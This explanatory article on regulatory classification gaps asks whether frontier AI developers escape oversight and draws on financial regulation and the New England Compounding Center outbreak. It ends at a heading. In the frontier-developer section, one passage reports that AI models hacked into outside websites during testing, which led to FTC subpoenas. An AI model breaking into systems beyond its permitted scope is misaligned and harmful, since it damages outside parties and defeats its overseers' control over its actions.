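# Regulatory Classification Gaps and Whether AI Developers Escape Oversight

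## How duties attach to categories, and the claim about AI developers

A regulatory classification gap exists where a risky activity gets little or no oversight because of its legal category, or because it has none. These gaps can arise because most regulators may supervise only what their statutes name. A food inspector, for example, may inspect a restaurant kitchen but not a chemistry laboratory. The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between what a regulator may supervise and what it may not. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have argued about where that boundary lies for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

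The best-known version of the complaint comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He told Fortune (2025) that the AI industry in the United States is "less regulated than sandwiches". He explained the comparison in a January 2026 interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, *En EEUU, la inteligencia artificial está menos regulada que un bocadillo*. He said a shop may not sell its first sandwich until a health inspector has approved the kitchen, while a company needs nobody's approval to sell a superintelligence. His comparison concerns only permission before a sale, and governments have other ways to oversee a business.

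### Forms of oversight

Under a licensing scheme, a firm needs permission before it acts. The regulator decides what information the application must include, and it can stop the activity by refusing the licence or later revoking it. Tegmark has medicines in mind when he calls for "an FDA for AI". As Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, so officials examine a drug well before it goes on sale.

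Registration is weaker than licensing because the firm tells the authorities who it is and what it does without waiting for approval, much as a corporation registers in each state where it does business. Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of expert workshops about frontier AI in 2023, described a registry of large models in which developers would tell the regulator how much computing power each model took, key facts about its training data and design, how it performed on tests, and what the firm does about safety and security. If the law let people use, sell or buy only registered models, legitimate developers would have a reason to register. The registry would not stop any developer that files the form, but it would give the regulator a list of developers to question and some idea of what to ask. Toner and Fist thought this far more feasible at the time than licences to train models,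 partly because agencies had so few people who understood the technology.

Inspectors see ordinary operations, including when nothing goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps staff on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. Inspectors' powers to stop an activity vary, and may range from issuing a written warning to ordering a site to close.

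Incident reporting is less of a burden on both sides. The firm tells the regulator when something has gone wrong, usually within hours or days, and the regulator can then step in or warn others. Kwon and Casper argue that this approach is limited because officials learn of an accident without having seen the normal operations that preceded it, so they have no baseline for noticing a developing problem.

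After-the-fact liability needs no specialised regulator. When someone suffers harm or a prosecutor suspects an offence, a court decides whether the firm must pay or stop. The court sees only the evidence the parties can obtain, and sees it late. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that the threat of liability works long before any trial, because investors will not fund products that carry heavy liability. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks. If it hides them, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can block the offering; if it discloses them, investors stay away and the company never builds the product. She credits liability with making cars safer and with forcing drugmakers to disclose dangers that regulators had missed. This deterrent depends on investors expecting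 a court to award damages for the harm, which is a weak assumption for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm many times over. Liability can also be slow. The columnist Hiltzik recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that a court order in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after the devastation in the Sacramento Valley had become obvious.

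### What brings a rule into play

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule. Sometimes the trigger is the kind of organisation, and banks are the usual example. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that US law regulates many financial firms as firms because a lapse in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug law attaches to the product instead, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Each new drug therefore needs its own approval, whoever makes it.

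Some duties attach to an activity. Anyone who drives a car on a public road needs a licence, whether they are a courier or on holiday. Other duties depend on place, so a restaurant answers to the health department of the city where its kitchen is. Many rules also apply only above a certain size. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist write that many people and businesses then began splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

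Legislators often combine triggers, such as the type of product and the size of the firm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its heavier duties on companies that develop a "frontier model" and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*.

A sector regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), oversees one industry, while a general power applies regardless of a firm's industry. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies in most lines of business over unfair or deceptive practices. Export control is also a general power.

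CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how far sector regulators could go with AI and concluded that virtually every sector where people may use it already has at least one federal regulator. In its worked example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally has authority over AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though it would need to update its procedures for software assurance, pilot licensing and several other matters. This finding concerns the use of AI, and the FAA deals with a general-purpose model only when someone uses it in one of those settings, not when a company builds it. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, states that the US federal government does not currently regulate the building of such models, while the European Union, California and New York do.

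### What a frontier developer does

An AI developer's work starts in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that the developer owns or rents. The rules for these sites are mostly those for any big industrial site, such as planning permission, grid connection and limits on generator emissions, and they do not depend on what the chips are computing.

The company trains a model on those chips by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Copyright and privacy law can apply to the training data. The amount of computation used in training can also put the model in a separate legal category. Sexton puts the thresholds at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

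Staff then test the model, including whether it can break into computers. A test that stays inside the laboratory may trigger no rule, but if the model breaks into outside computers, hacking laws apply regardless of who is responsible. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked into outside websites, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers who instruct AI agents in such tests should be liable for the harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

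Next, or at the same time, the company's own staff use the model to write code and help with research on the next model, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Many duties do not apply until a model is released. The California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public reports required at launch. Kwon and Casper add that both laws separately require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

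Selling access to a model triggers far more duties, whether the customer is a person with a chatbot subscription or a firm that connects the model to its own software. Consumer protection and product liability law apply. In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human, and another statute bars AI products from using words that falsely imply a healthcare licence. Mondaq lists dozens of such state rules.

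Some developers also publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. On a natural reading, this too makes the model available to third parties. But the developer then has no customer accounts to close, and rules for chatbot operators apply to whoever runs the copy.

### The argument in premises

Tegmark's remark is a slogan. The argument that would support it has four premises, and different writers defend different parts of it.

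1. **Oversight duties attach mainly through categories.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the state's law, describes the basic design problem of regulation as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, and calls thresholds a standard way to do it. The EU's AI Act sorts systems and models into classes, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that systems outside those classes are largely outside the Act.

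2. **Existing law has no category for the developers' riskiest activities, and no general power fills the space.** Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed what US agencies could already do. They judged that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a government that leans on laws written for other purposes and other industries.

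3. **The new frontier categories miss much of what matters.** California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were modest ones that mirror industry practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan press a deeper objection to rules that attach to models. Suppose a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and a foreign government steals it, or fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Neither danger is a feature of any model, so requirements about the handling of models will not catch it.

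4. **Nobody independent checks who belongs in the categories.** Kwon and Casper describe a circle. To show that a company falls under a law, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power the company used and what its models can do. It often cannot compel the company to hand over those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

5. **So developers escape oversight.**

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Even if the new categories had many gaps and nobody checked them, developers would not escape oversight if an older or more general power covered the same conduct. The conclusion also depends on which form of oversight is meant. A firm that needs no licence to release a model may still face a lawsuit when the model does damage, so someone who says AI is unregulated and someone who says plenty of law applies can both be describing that firm correctly.

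### Two rival views

One rival view is that existing powers already reach the developers. Its most prominent advocate is Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden. Her October 2026 essay *Slippery slop* argues that AI executives are wrong to talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum. Product liability law covers defective or dangerous goods, tort law forbids negligence and recklessness, consumer protection law can apply when a business injures people by failing to take precautions, and criminal law covers the worst corporate conduct. Several judges have already found such lawsuits against AI companies viable at the initial stage. Khan does not think existing laws are enough, and also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

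Officials have begun to act on this view. State attorneys general are applying consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long, and The News International reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath.

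The federal government has even blocked access to models without any statute about AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who recount the episode, treat it as a stopgap and cite legal scholars who consider such action less accountable and less stable than ordinary regulation. A federal "voluntary framework" for frontier models followed in August, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only.

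The other rival view is that the law may be adequate on paper, but regulators have too few inspectors and too little will to enforce it. This would be an enforcement gap, in which a rule covers the activity but the regulator does not inspect or act. Evidence that officials had authority and did not use it would support this view, whereas evidence that an official wanted to intervene but lacked the authority would point to a missing category.

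CSET found shortages of expert staff and agreed methods for testing AI, and warned that agencies would struggle to govern the technology without them. In an interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan spoke of extraordinary "backsliding on law enforcement" against powerful interests, so she partly agrees with both rival views. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, had agreements with three major AI companies by May 2026. KEYT reported that the White House told CAISI to delete the announcement, then to step back and stop communicating with the public.

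A firm that helps to choose its category can also steer itself towards a regulator with less capacity to oversee it. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, urged Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Hiltzik explained in the Los Angeles Times that he did so because the commission was underfunded and overstretched, while the SEC, the obvious alternative, had money and was sceptical of crypto.

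## Kinds of classification gap and why they arise

A risky activity can escape oversight because of its legal category in six main ways.

- No category exists. US federal law has categories for airlines, banks and drugmakers, but none for a company that trains a powerful AI model.
- An exemption covers the case. Suppose a city exempts home kitchens from inspection so that people can sell jam at fairs, and a delivery company then cooks thousands of meals a week in rented home kitchens.
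- A list omits the hazard. The Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals for its accident-prevention rules did not include the fertilizer that exploded at a store in West, Texas, in 2013.
- The boundary between two regulators is in dispute. The Massachusetts pharmacy whose contaminated injections caused a deadly outbreak in 2012 sat between the state, which oversaw pharmacies, and the FDA, which oversaw drug manufacturers.
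- The firm sits below a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies only to large AI developers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that laws of this type may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.
- The firm chooses its own category. The operator of the Titan submersible called its paying customers "mission specialists", although carrying passengers would have meant stricter rules.

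A single case can fit two of these descriptions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the example of legislation on crops altered with recombinant DNA, genetic material cut and joined in a laboratory. Developers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes, and still obtained modified crops they could sell. The legislation omits a technique, and developers chose their regulatory category by switching to it. Whether the omission is dangerous depends on whether mutagenesis carries the health risks that worried the public, which is a separate scientific question.

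### Weak enforcement and deliberate exclusions

A classification gap exists when a statute does not cover a firm, so a judge would dismiss a case brought against it under that statute. This differs from an enforcement gap, in which the regulator already has the legal power to act against the firm. More money for inspectors would not close a classification gap.

Writers use these terms differently. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, uses "enforcement gap" for cases in which officials can see a violation but nobody has the authority to impose consequences. One of its examples is AI reporting without any power to pause the work. In the sense used here, that is a classification problem, because the company has been placed in a lenient category and hiring more people to read its reports would not give anyone the power to pause the work.

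Other gaps are deliberate exclusions, where lawmakers considered an activity and left it out for a reason. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample and explains that a separate legal regime governs AI in these fields. Governments often do not publish those rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. A good reason for excluding an activity does not prove that someone else is overseeing its risks.

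### Why categories miss their targets

Officials cannot measure danger directly, so lawmakers pick something measurable that tends to go with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what anyone can measure. Any such proxy will miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that a threshold for computing power could miss a misinformation bot that needs little of it and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot.

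Vaguer wording does not remove the difficulty, because companies then choose their own category. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) contrasts rules, which policymakers write in detail, with principles, which companies interpret before deciding how best to comply. A principle such as "manage serious risks" lists no hazards, so it cannot omit one, but it leaves the company to judge whether it has a serious risk.

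Categories also carry over assumptions from older industries. Kwon and Casper find that frontier AI laws inherit product regulation's assumption that risk comes from use outside the company, once a product is on the market.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

Even a well-chosen category can create a gap once its rules start to cost firms money. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that effective regulation penalises firms inside the perimeter compared with those just outside it, so business moves out.

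*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, describes how business moves outside the regulatory perimeter. An effective rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise do, which usually lowers their profits. Investors and customers then find better terms outside the perimeter, and regulated firms open connected companies there to keep that business. Borrowing and lending grow outside the perimeter, where officials have less information and firms may manage their risks less carefully.

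In a hypothetical example of this effect, banks lend £1,000 in total at 5% interest, mostly using money they borrow at 4%. For every £100 loan, the bank's owners put in £5 of their own money, called capital, which absorbs the first losses. The bank earns £5 on the loan and pays £3.80 on the £95 it borrowed, leaving the owners £1.20, a 24% return on their £5.

A regulator now requires £10 of capital for every £100 a bank lends. The bank pays £3.60 on the £90 it borrows and keeps £1.40, so the owners' return drops to 14%. Finance companies, which the rule does not cover, can still earn 24% on the same loan. Over time, £400 of the lending moves to them.

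Then a recession comes and lenders lose 6% of their loans. The banks lose £36 on their £600 of loans, but they have £60 of capital and survive. The finance companies lose £24 on their £400 with only £20 of capital, so they fail and cannot repay all their creditors. If no lending had moved, the banks would have lost £60 with £100 of capital, and every lender would have survived. Without the rule, the banks would have lost £60 with only £50 of capital and failed. The rule still helped, but less than a bank inspector would think, because the inspector visits only banks, and they are all sound.

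*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* explains that in a crisis, frightened creditors move their money from unregulated firms to protected ones, forcing the unregulated firms to sell assets quickly. Losses can also return to the regulated firms. Before 2007, banks had set up legally separate investment vehicles, and when markets turned, much of the risk went back onto the banks' own books.

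Britain went through the whole sequence in the 1970s. Regulatory and other constraints on the main banks left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the controls. The property market collapsed in autumn 1973, along with the fringe banks. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks.

Even so, the unregulated sector does not always grow. In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) measured the share of US financial-sector assets held by institutions that nobody supervises for financial soundness. That share stayed near 35% from 1980 until the late 1990s and has since fallen to about a quarter. The shorter-term evidence is mixed. Unregulated institutions played a larger part in the credit boom before the 2007–08 crisis, as Goodhart's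 argument would predict, but the boom of the mid-1980s took place mainly among regulated institutions. The data leave out hedge funds and private equity firms, which is a serious omission for this purpose, and the researchers make no causal claims.

The boundary problem also arises only if a rule is burdensome enough that firms want to avoid it. If the state frontier AI laws mostly mirror industry practice, as CSIS found, AI developers have little reason to rearrange their businesses today. The problem would then become serious only if lawmakers passed stricter rules. Goodhart and his co-authors treat a lack of avoidance as a warning sign, because it may mean the regulation is ineffective.

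### What rules about entities and activities miss

Where business moves depends on whether the rule is entity-based, like most bank regulation, or activity-based, like the requirement to hold a driving licence. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2014) used a grid of entities and activities to show what each type misses. The grid below does the same for two imaginary rules, an entity-based rule for banks and an activity-based rule for lending.

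| | Lending | Leasing equipment | Buying company bonds | Guaranteeing debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Both rules | Bank rule | Bank rule | Bank rule |
| Leasing company | Lending rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Investment fund | Lending rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |

If a rule covers only banks, lending can move to leasing companies. This happened in Croatia, which capped the growth of bank lending in 2003. Bank credit slowed, but the IMF reports that the loans and leases of domestic leasing companies grew by more than 100% that year and by more than 40% a year over the next two. In 2007 the authorities extended the cap to the funding of leasing companies.

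A rule for lending would have covered the leasing companies' loans but not their leases. Yet leasing a lorry is much like borrowing to buy one, since the customer gets the lorry now and makes monthly payments afterwards. According to the note to the IMF grid, the weakness of activity-based rules is that firms can switch to an activity that the rule does not cover but that has a similar economic result.

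Even with both rules in force, half the squares in the table have no rule. The IMF recommended combining the two types and drawing each broadly, so that an entity-based rule covers a whole sector and an activity-based rule covers a cluster of activities, such as all lending that depends on short-term funding. *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* (Pessoa, 2026) argues that financial regulators still organise their work mainly around kinds of institution, while risk passes through banks, funds and clearing houses alike. Pessoa does not want every fund regulated like a bank, but wants officials to be able to see similar risks whatever their legal form.

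AI laws can fail in both of these ways. Most financial services regulation requires a firm to get authorisation before it offers a service. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the EU's AI Act instead regulates three activities: making a system available, placing it on the market and putting it into service. A developer could therefore do something just as risky that counts as none of the three. A law for large developers can apply to everything such a company does, but it misses a small company that does the same things.

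### When several regulators could act

A gap can also persist when many agencies have some power over a problem. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the legal scholar William Buzbee compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each one gains from adding an animal but shares the damage with everyone else. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and agencies neglect it. An agency that takes on the problem pays for the work, angers an industry and risks blame for mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to people outside its jurisdiction. If it does nothing, voters cannot easily tell which of several agencies is at fault. Urban sprawl is an example, since cities, states and federal agencies all influence it and none is responsible for the whole.

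Suppose that any one of five agencies could investigate a hazard for $10 million. The investigation would be worth $30 million to the public, spread evenly across the five jurisdictions. Each agency would then spend $10 million to bring $6 million of benefit to the people it answers to, so each waits for another to go first. Nobody carries out an investigation worth three times its cost. (These figures, too, are invented.)

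This is a failure of enforcement, not a classification gap, if any one of the agencies has the legal power to deal with the entire hazard. If each agency can deal with only part of it, some of the hazard may fall outside every agency's authority. AI in the United States looks more like the second case, since each sector regulator oversees the use of models in its own field but not their development.

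### When the firm makes the gap

A firm benefits from a regulatory commons without doing anything, whereas in regulatory arbitrage it arranges its business to fall into a more lenient category without changing what it does in substance. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes arbitrage as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. For example, a company might design a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity when a regulator checks its capital. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) uses this example but concludes that the inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself.

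Regulatory arbitrage is less common than its rewards would suggest. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) examines why, starting with earlier work by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer. He identified legal, professional, ethical and political constraints on firms, as well as the cost of making new arrangements.

A firm can avoid a category without engaging in arbitrage. When regulation begins at a certain size, firms tend to cluster just below it, and *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* proposes to use this tendency by having supervisors offer large hedge funds a choice between shrinking and accepting regulation. Most would shrink, which the paper considers a good outcome because a small fund can fail without disrupting a whole market, though it concedes that many small funds acting alike could still cause trouble. A fund that shrinks has changed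 what it does in substance, unlike someone who splits a $15,000 transaction in two to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule.

The same test works for AI. A developer that stays below a computing threshold by training a weaker model has reduced the risk, but one that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power has left the regulated category without reducing the risk.

### Two hard cases

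Lawmakers often exempt start-ups to spare them the cost of compliance. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, well-designed regulation imposes burdens in proportion to the risk, and firms should have the resources to comply. An exemption on those grounds is a reasoned exclusion as long as small firms pose small risks. But if a company of ten people releases an AI agent as capable as a large developer's, the reason for exempting that company no longer applies, and the exemption becomes a gap in its case, though it can still be sensible for thousands of other firms. Anyone who calls an exemption a gap therefore needs evidence about the risk, which the wording of the statute cannot provide.

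A new technology that no legislature has considered is harder to classify. No statute mentions it, but the general law of fraud, negligence and contract still applies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that this law is usually enough and that judges can adapt it case by case. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it and then legislate. In his view, the resulting laws tend to favour established companies, which have the most influence over them, and then go out of date because revising rules is slow and legally risky for agencies.

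Dickinson's argument shows that the lack of a statute specific to a technology does not prove a regulatory gap. A gap exists only if general law also leaves the technology's risks with little or no oversight. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue under existing law, so the lack of a chatbot statute may not matter much. The argument is weaker for a disaster that nobody could undo or pay for, because a missing regulatory category can leave a gap in oversight before the harm occurs, even though liability law applies in full.

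### Gaps that may be worth their cost

Removing every boundary would mean regulating everyone alike or regulating nobody. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* rejects both options for finance, so some business will always be just outside the perimeter. The report sees no reason to regulate every small broker or hedge fund when only a handful are large enough for their failure to disrupt the financial system. It also argues that a regulator can welcome risk moving elsewhere. British bank regulators, for example, were relieved that foreign banks, rather than British ones, had financed Canary Wharf, a large office development in London.

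Dickinson worries more that premature rules may lock in early designs, discourage experiments and push innovation towards less regulated fields. These losses are hard to weigh against the harm from a classification gap because nobody can count the products that companies never built.

A gap is easiest to justify when the people who take the risk also bear the losses. That was not true of Britain's fringe banks, because the authorities, who had left them outside the controls, felt obliged to rescue many of them. Goodhart and his co-authors therefore advise regulators to put the perimeter where few customers are likely to cross it, and to leave outside only firms that the state would really allow to fail. An AI company could meet that condition if its failure would hurt only its investors, but not if its model could injure people who had never dealt with the company.

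## Cases outside AI: a pharmacy, a fertilizer store and a submersible

Between 2012 and 2023, a pharmacy, a fertilizer store and a submersible company each had a fatal disaster while in a regulatory category that brought little oversight. Whether those categories caused the deaths depends on what stricter ones would have required and on what officials did with the powers they already had.

### The New England Compounding Center

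Pharmacists compound a drug when they mix or alter ingredients for a particular patient, for example to leave out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. State pharmacy boards traditionally oversee compounding, while the FDA oversees drug manufacturers, according to *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. A manufacturer must register with the FDA, follow federal manufacturing standards and get approval for each new drug. In 2013, the fee for a single application could reach almost $2 million. An ordinary pharmacy does not have to register with the FDA, which generally cannot demand its records.

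The New England Compounding Center (NECC) opened in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1998 with a special pharmacy licence. It could compound drugs without running an ordinary pharmacy, but state law required an individual patient's prescription for every dose. NECC shipped drugs in bulk anyway. It hid this with fake prescriptions in the names of celebrities and fictional people, including "Michael Jackson" and "Diana Ross", according to the Department of Justice's *Former Owner of Defunct New England Compounding Center Resentenced to 14 Years*. It eventually held licences to ship to at least 45 states.

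In the summer of 2012 the company produced three fungus-contaminated batches of a steroid for spinal injections. About 17,000 vials went to 23 states. The CDC, the federal public health agency, eventually counted 753 infected patients and 64 deaths from the outbreak, while documents in the later criminal case put the toll at more than 100. In 2021 a federal judge sentenced Barry Cadden, the pharmacist who ran and partly owned NECC, to 14 and a half years in prison for racketeering and fraud.

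#### An unclear line between pharmacy and manufacturer

Congress had tried in 1997 to settle who counts as a compounder. Under section 503A of the federal drug law, a pharmacy could skip drug approval and federal manufacturing standards if it made a drug for an identified patient and did not advertise it. Pharmacies challenged the advertising ban, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the ban violated free speech and that the whole section was therefore invalid. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2002 without deciding whether the rest of the section was still valid. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, later held that it was.

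The FDA therefore worked under three sets of rules. In the Fifth Circuit's states it applied what was left of section 503A, and in the Ninth Circuit's states it applied its own policy guide. Everywhere else, including Massachusetts, it consulted both.

The FDA also could not demand records from a pharmacy that obeyed local law, regularly filled prescriptions and made drugs only as part of its retail business. Some compounders cited this exemption and turned inspectors away. From 2002 to 2012 the FDA had to obtain 25 warrants across all the products it regulates, 11 of them to enter compounders' premises or see their records. Officials told GAO that the delay in getting a warrant could give a firm time to clean up or alter its records.

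The provision was also circular, because a company that claimed to be an ordinary pharmacy could refuse to hand over its order forms, even though those forms could show that it was selling in bulk and was not an ordinary pharmacy. Kwon and Casper find the same circularity in AI law.

The FDA had no list of compounders either. Some pharmacies voluntarily registered as manufacturers and then advertised themselves as "FDA-registered". The FDA did not hold them to manufacturing standards, because they made no FDA-approved drugs. Some states left them alone because they assumed the FDA was overseeing them, so registering with the FDA could leave a pharmacy with less oversight.

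#### What officials already knew

The authorities still knew about NECC. In 2002 the FDA learned that at least two patients had been hospitalized with meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid that caused the later outbreak. It tested 16 unused vials and found bacteria in five. *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012*, a 2012 staff report for the Senate's health committee (HELP), describes a February 2003 meeting at which federal and state officials discussed whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. They decided it was a compounder, and the FDA left the matter to Massachusetts. Yet the FDA's inspection report, dated five days later, recommended that NECC stop production until it could make drugs reliably, and that the FDA go to court if the state would not act.

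Massachusetts did not doubt its authority, since it had issued the licence and could revoke it. In 2004 the state pharmacy board voted for a public censure and probation. NECC's lawyer replied that the resulting costs in other states would be "devastating". In January 2006 the board accepted a private settlement that required an outside consulting firm to check the company's work. The firm found holes in four of eight gloves staff wore to compound drugs, but by April it judged NECC largely compliant. Six days later a jury convicted two of the firm's executives of crimes that included fraud. The board closed the case in June.

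Claims Journal reported that state officials had also given Cadden a seat on a task force studying how to oversee compounding. In July 2012, while NECC was still making the contaminated steroid, Colorado sent the Massachusetts board photographic evidence that the company was shipping drugs without prescriptions. The board's executive director received the complaint by email, and the staff did nothing about it.

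The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006, more than two years after the inspection that prompted it, and threatened to seize products or seek a court order. In 2008 the agency repeated the threat and promised to check at a future inspection, but it took no further action until the outbreak. Between 2002 and May 2012, the FDA could identify 194 inspections of compounding pharmacies, which led to at least 31 warning letters. It took no enforcement action against any of the firms that received them. For 2012, it planned to assign the equivalent of two full-time investigators to inspecting compounding pharmacies.

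The FDA's handling of a sister company suggests that a different label might not have led it to act against NECC. NECC's owners opened Ameridose in 2006 to supply hospitals, and registered it with the FDA as a manufacturer. The comparison is imperfect, because registration alone did not subject Ameridose to manufacturing standards. But FDA inspectors visited in 2008 and found a serious fault, which was that the company shipped drugs before the results of sterility tests came back. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority* (2013) reports that staff drafted a warning letter, but concerns about a single sentence delayed it for months, until the agency decided that the inspection was too old and never sent it.

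#### Whether the FDA had the power to act

The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, blamed the statute, testifying that "gaps and ambiguities in the law" had hampered the agency (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The second Senate report partly supported this account. It found that by 2008 the FDA seemed unable to weigh the risk of losing in court against the risk to patients, but it also criticised the agency for poor procedures and weak leadership.

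Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the FDA already had the power it needed. Michael Carome argued in *Proposed Compromise Compounding Bill Threatens Patient Safety* that NECC was illegally manufacturing drugs, and that the FDA could act against any pharmacy that did so. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually campaigns against regulation, agreed. Conko and Arnett wrote in *Compound Fracture* that the FDA had long neglected its authority over large-scale compounders while pursuing minor infractions by makers of approved drugs.

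Prosecutors charged Gregory Conigliaro, a co-owner of NECC, with conspiring to defraud the FDA. He had told the agency in 2004 that NECC was a small, family-run pharmacy. The indictment, as the First Circuit described it, alleged that NECC posed as a state-regulated pharmacy to avoid the closer oversight that manufacturers get. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge threw out the verdict in 2019 for "legal impossibility". The First Circuit restored the conviction in 2021. *Note of Caution to Compounding Pharmacies*, from the law firm BakerHostetler, explains that the court found the FDA had authority over drug manufacturers even though it had none over compounding pharmacies.

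The ruling favours Public Citizen's reading of the law, but the FDA could not have relied on it in 2003. Even a trial judge who had heard the evidence against NECC's managers disagreed with that reading. An official who took NECC to court that year could reasonably have feared losing.

If the FDA had treated NECC as a manufacturer and enforced the rules, the company could not lawfully have sold its steroid without federal approval, and it would have had to meet production standards that it plainly failed. That could have prevented the outbreak. Massachusetts could also have prevented it under NECC's existing category, because the state knew that the company was breaking the conditions of its licence and could have revoked the licence. The deaths were due more to an enforcement gap than to a classification gap. The unclear boundary made the enforcement gap worse by giving each regulator a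 reason to leave the company to the other, much as Buzbee's account of the regulatory commons predicts.

### The opt-in repair

Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. The act removed the advertising ban that had caused the conflicting rulings, so the rest of section 503A applied nationwide. It also created a voluntary category, the "outsourcing facility," for companies that make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. The main differences below are drawn from the 2013 audit and a 2016 follow-up by GAO.

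| | Ordinary compounder | Outsourcing facility | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers with the FDA | No | Yes, every year | Yes |
| Needs a prescription for each patient | Yes | No | No |
| Follows federal manufacturing standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs FDA approval for each new drug | No | No | Yes |
| Must report patients' bad reactions | No | Yes | Yes |
| FDA inspections | Not routine | On a schedule based on risk | Yes |

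A company that doesn't meet the conditions in either of the first two columns is legally a manufacturer, so a bulk producer has a strong reason to register as an outsourcing facility. In fiscal year 2025 an outsourcing facility paid an annual fee of $21,534, or $6,488 if it was small, and needed no drug approvals. A bulk producer has less reason to register if it expects to pass as an ordinary pharmacy, which pays the FDA nothing.

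Carome opposed the bill for the opposite reason. He thought the new category would attract too many firms, including established manufacturers that wanted to sell drugs without approval. In his view, Congress should have clarified the line between compounding and manufacturing and let the FDA inspect pharmacy records.

#### Who joined, and who got inspected

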